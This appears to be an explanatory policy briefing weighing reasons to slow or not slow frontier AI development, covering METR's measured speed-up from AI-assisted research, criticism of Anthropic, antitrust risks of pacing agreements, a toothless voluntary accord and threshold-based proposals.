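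**Reasons to act early.** If AI research speeds up suddenly, there may be no time afterwards to design inspections, train evaluators or negotiate with other countries. The non-profit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This doesn't show the speed-up will continue, but a planner who waits for proof of a runaway process may get it only after the process has begun. Some measures, such as better software security, would be useful even if no runaway process occurs.

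In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic's plans are too weak, that the company encourages rivals to race by competing to build superintelligence itself, and that its safety standards are nowhere near good enough to make up for that. The criticism shows that slowing down is not always cautious, because a six-week delay helps only if the problems that make a system dangerous can be solved in six weeks.

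**Reasons not to slow down yet.** Slower development would delay medicines and other benefits, and a country that slowed down alone might lose influence to one that didn't. According to the Brussels Times article, China has reasons to refuse an agreement because it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and appears to be catching up in AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA resisted Amodei's call. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but are less sure how much automation would speed up AI progress or create severe risks. They also worry that governments would carry out the policy badly.

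Companies that agree to slow AI development together may break American competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that courts could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output. The law firm says existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies may need government involvement or a new law.

A voluntary promise avoids some of those problems but may achieve little. In September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges it by the US legal standard for security agreements with foreign investors, which must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord requires no changes and mostly records what the signers believe each company should do.

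These objections are stronger against slowing all AI than against preparing to slow the riskiest work. Fist and colleagues therefore favour measures that have few downsides if the danger never appears, don't put careful companies at a disadvantage and don't restrict existing uses of AI. Governments would agree beforehand on thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, governments would offer AI companies incentives to move people and computers from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing systems. Choosing a threshold that gives enough warning is difficult, because a speed-up of the kind METR measured could come before either runaway progress or an ordinary slowdown.
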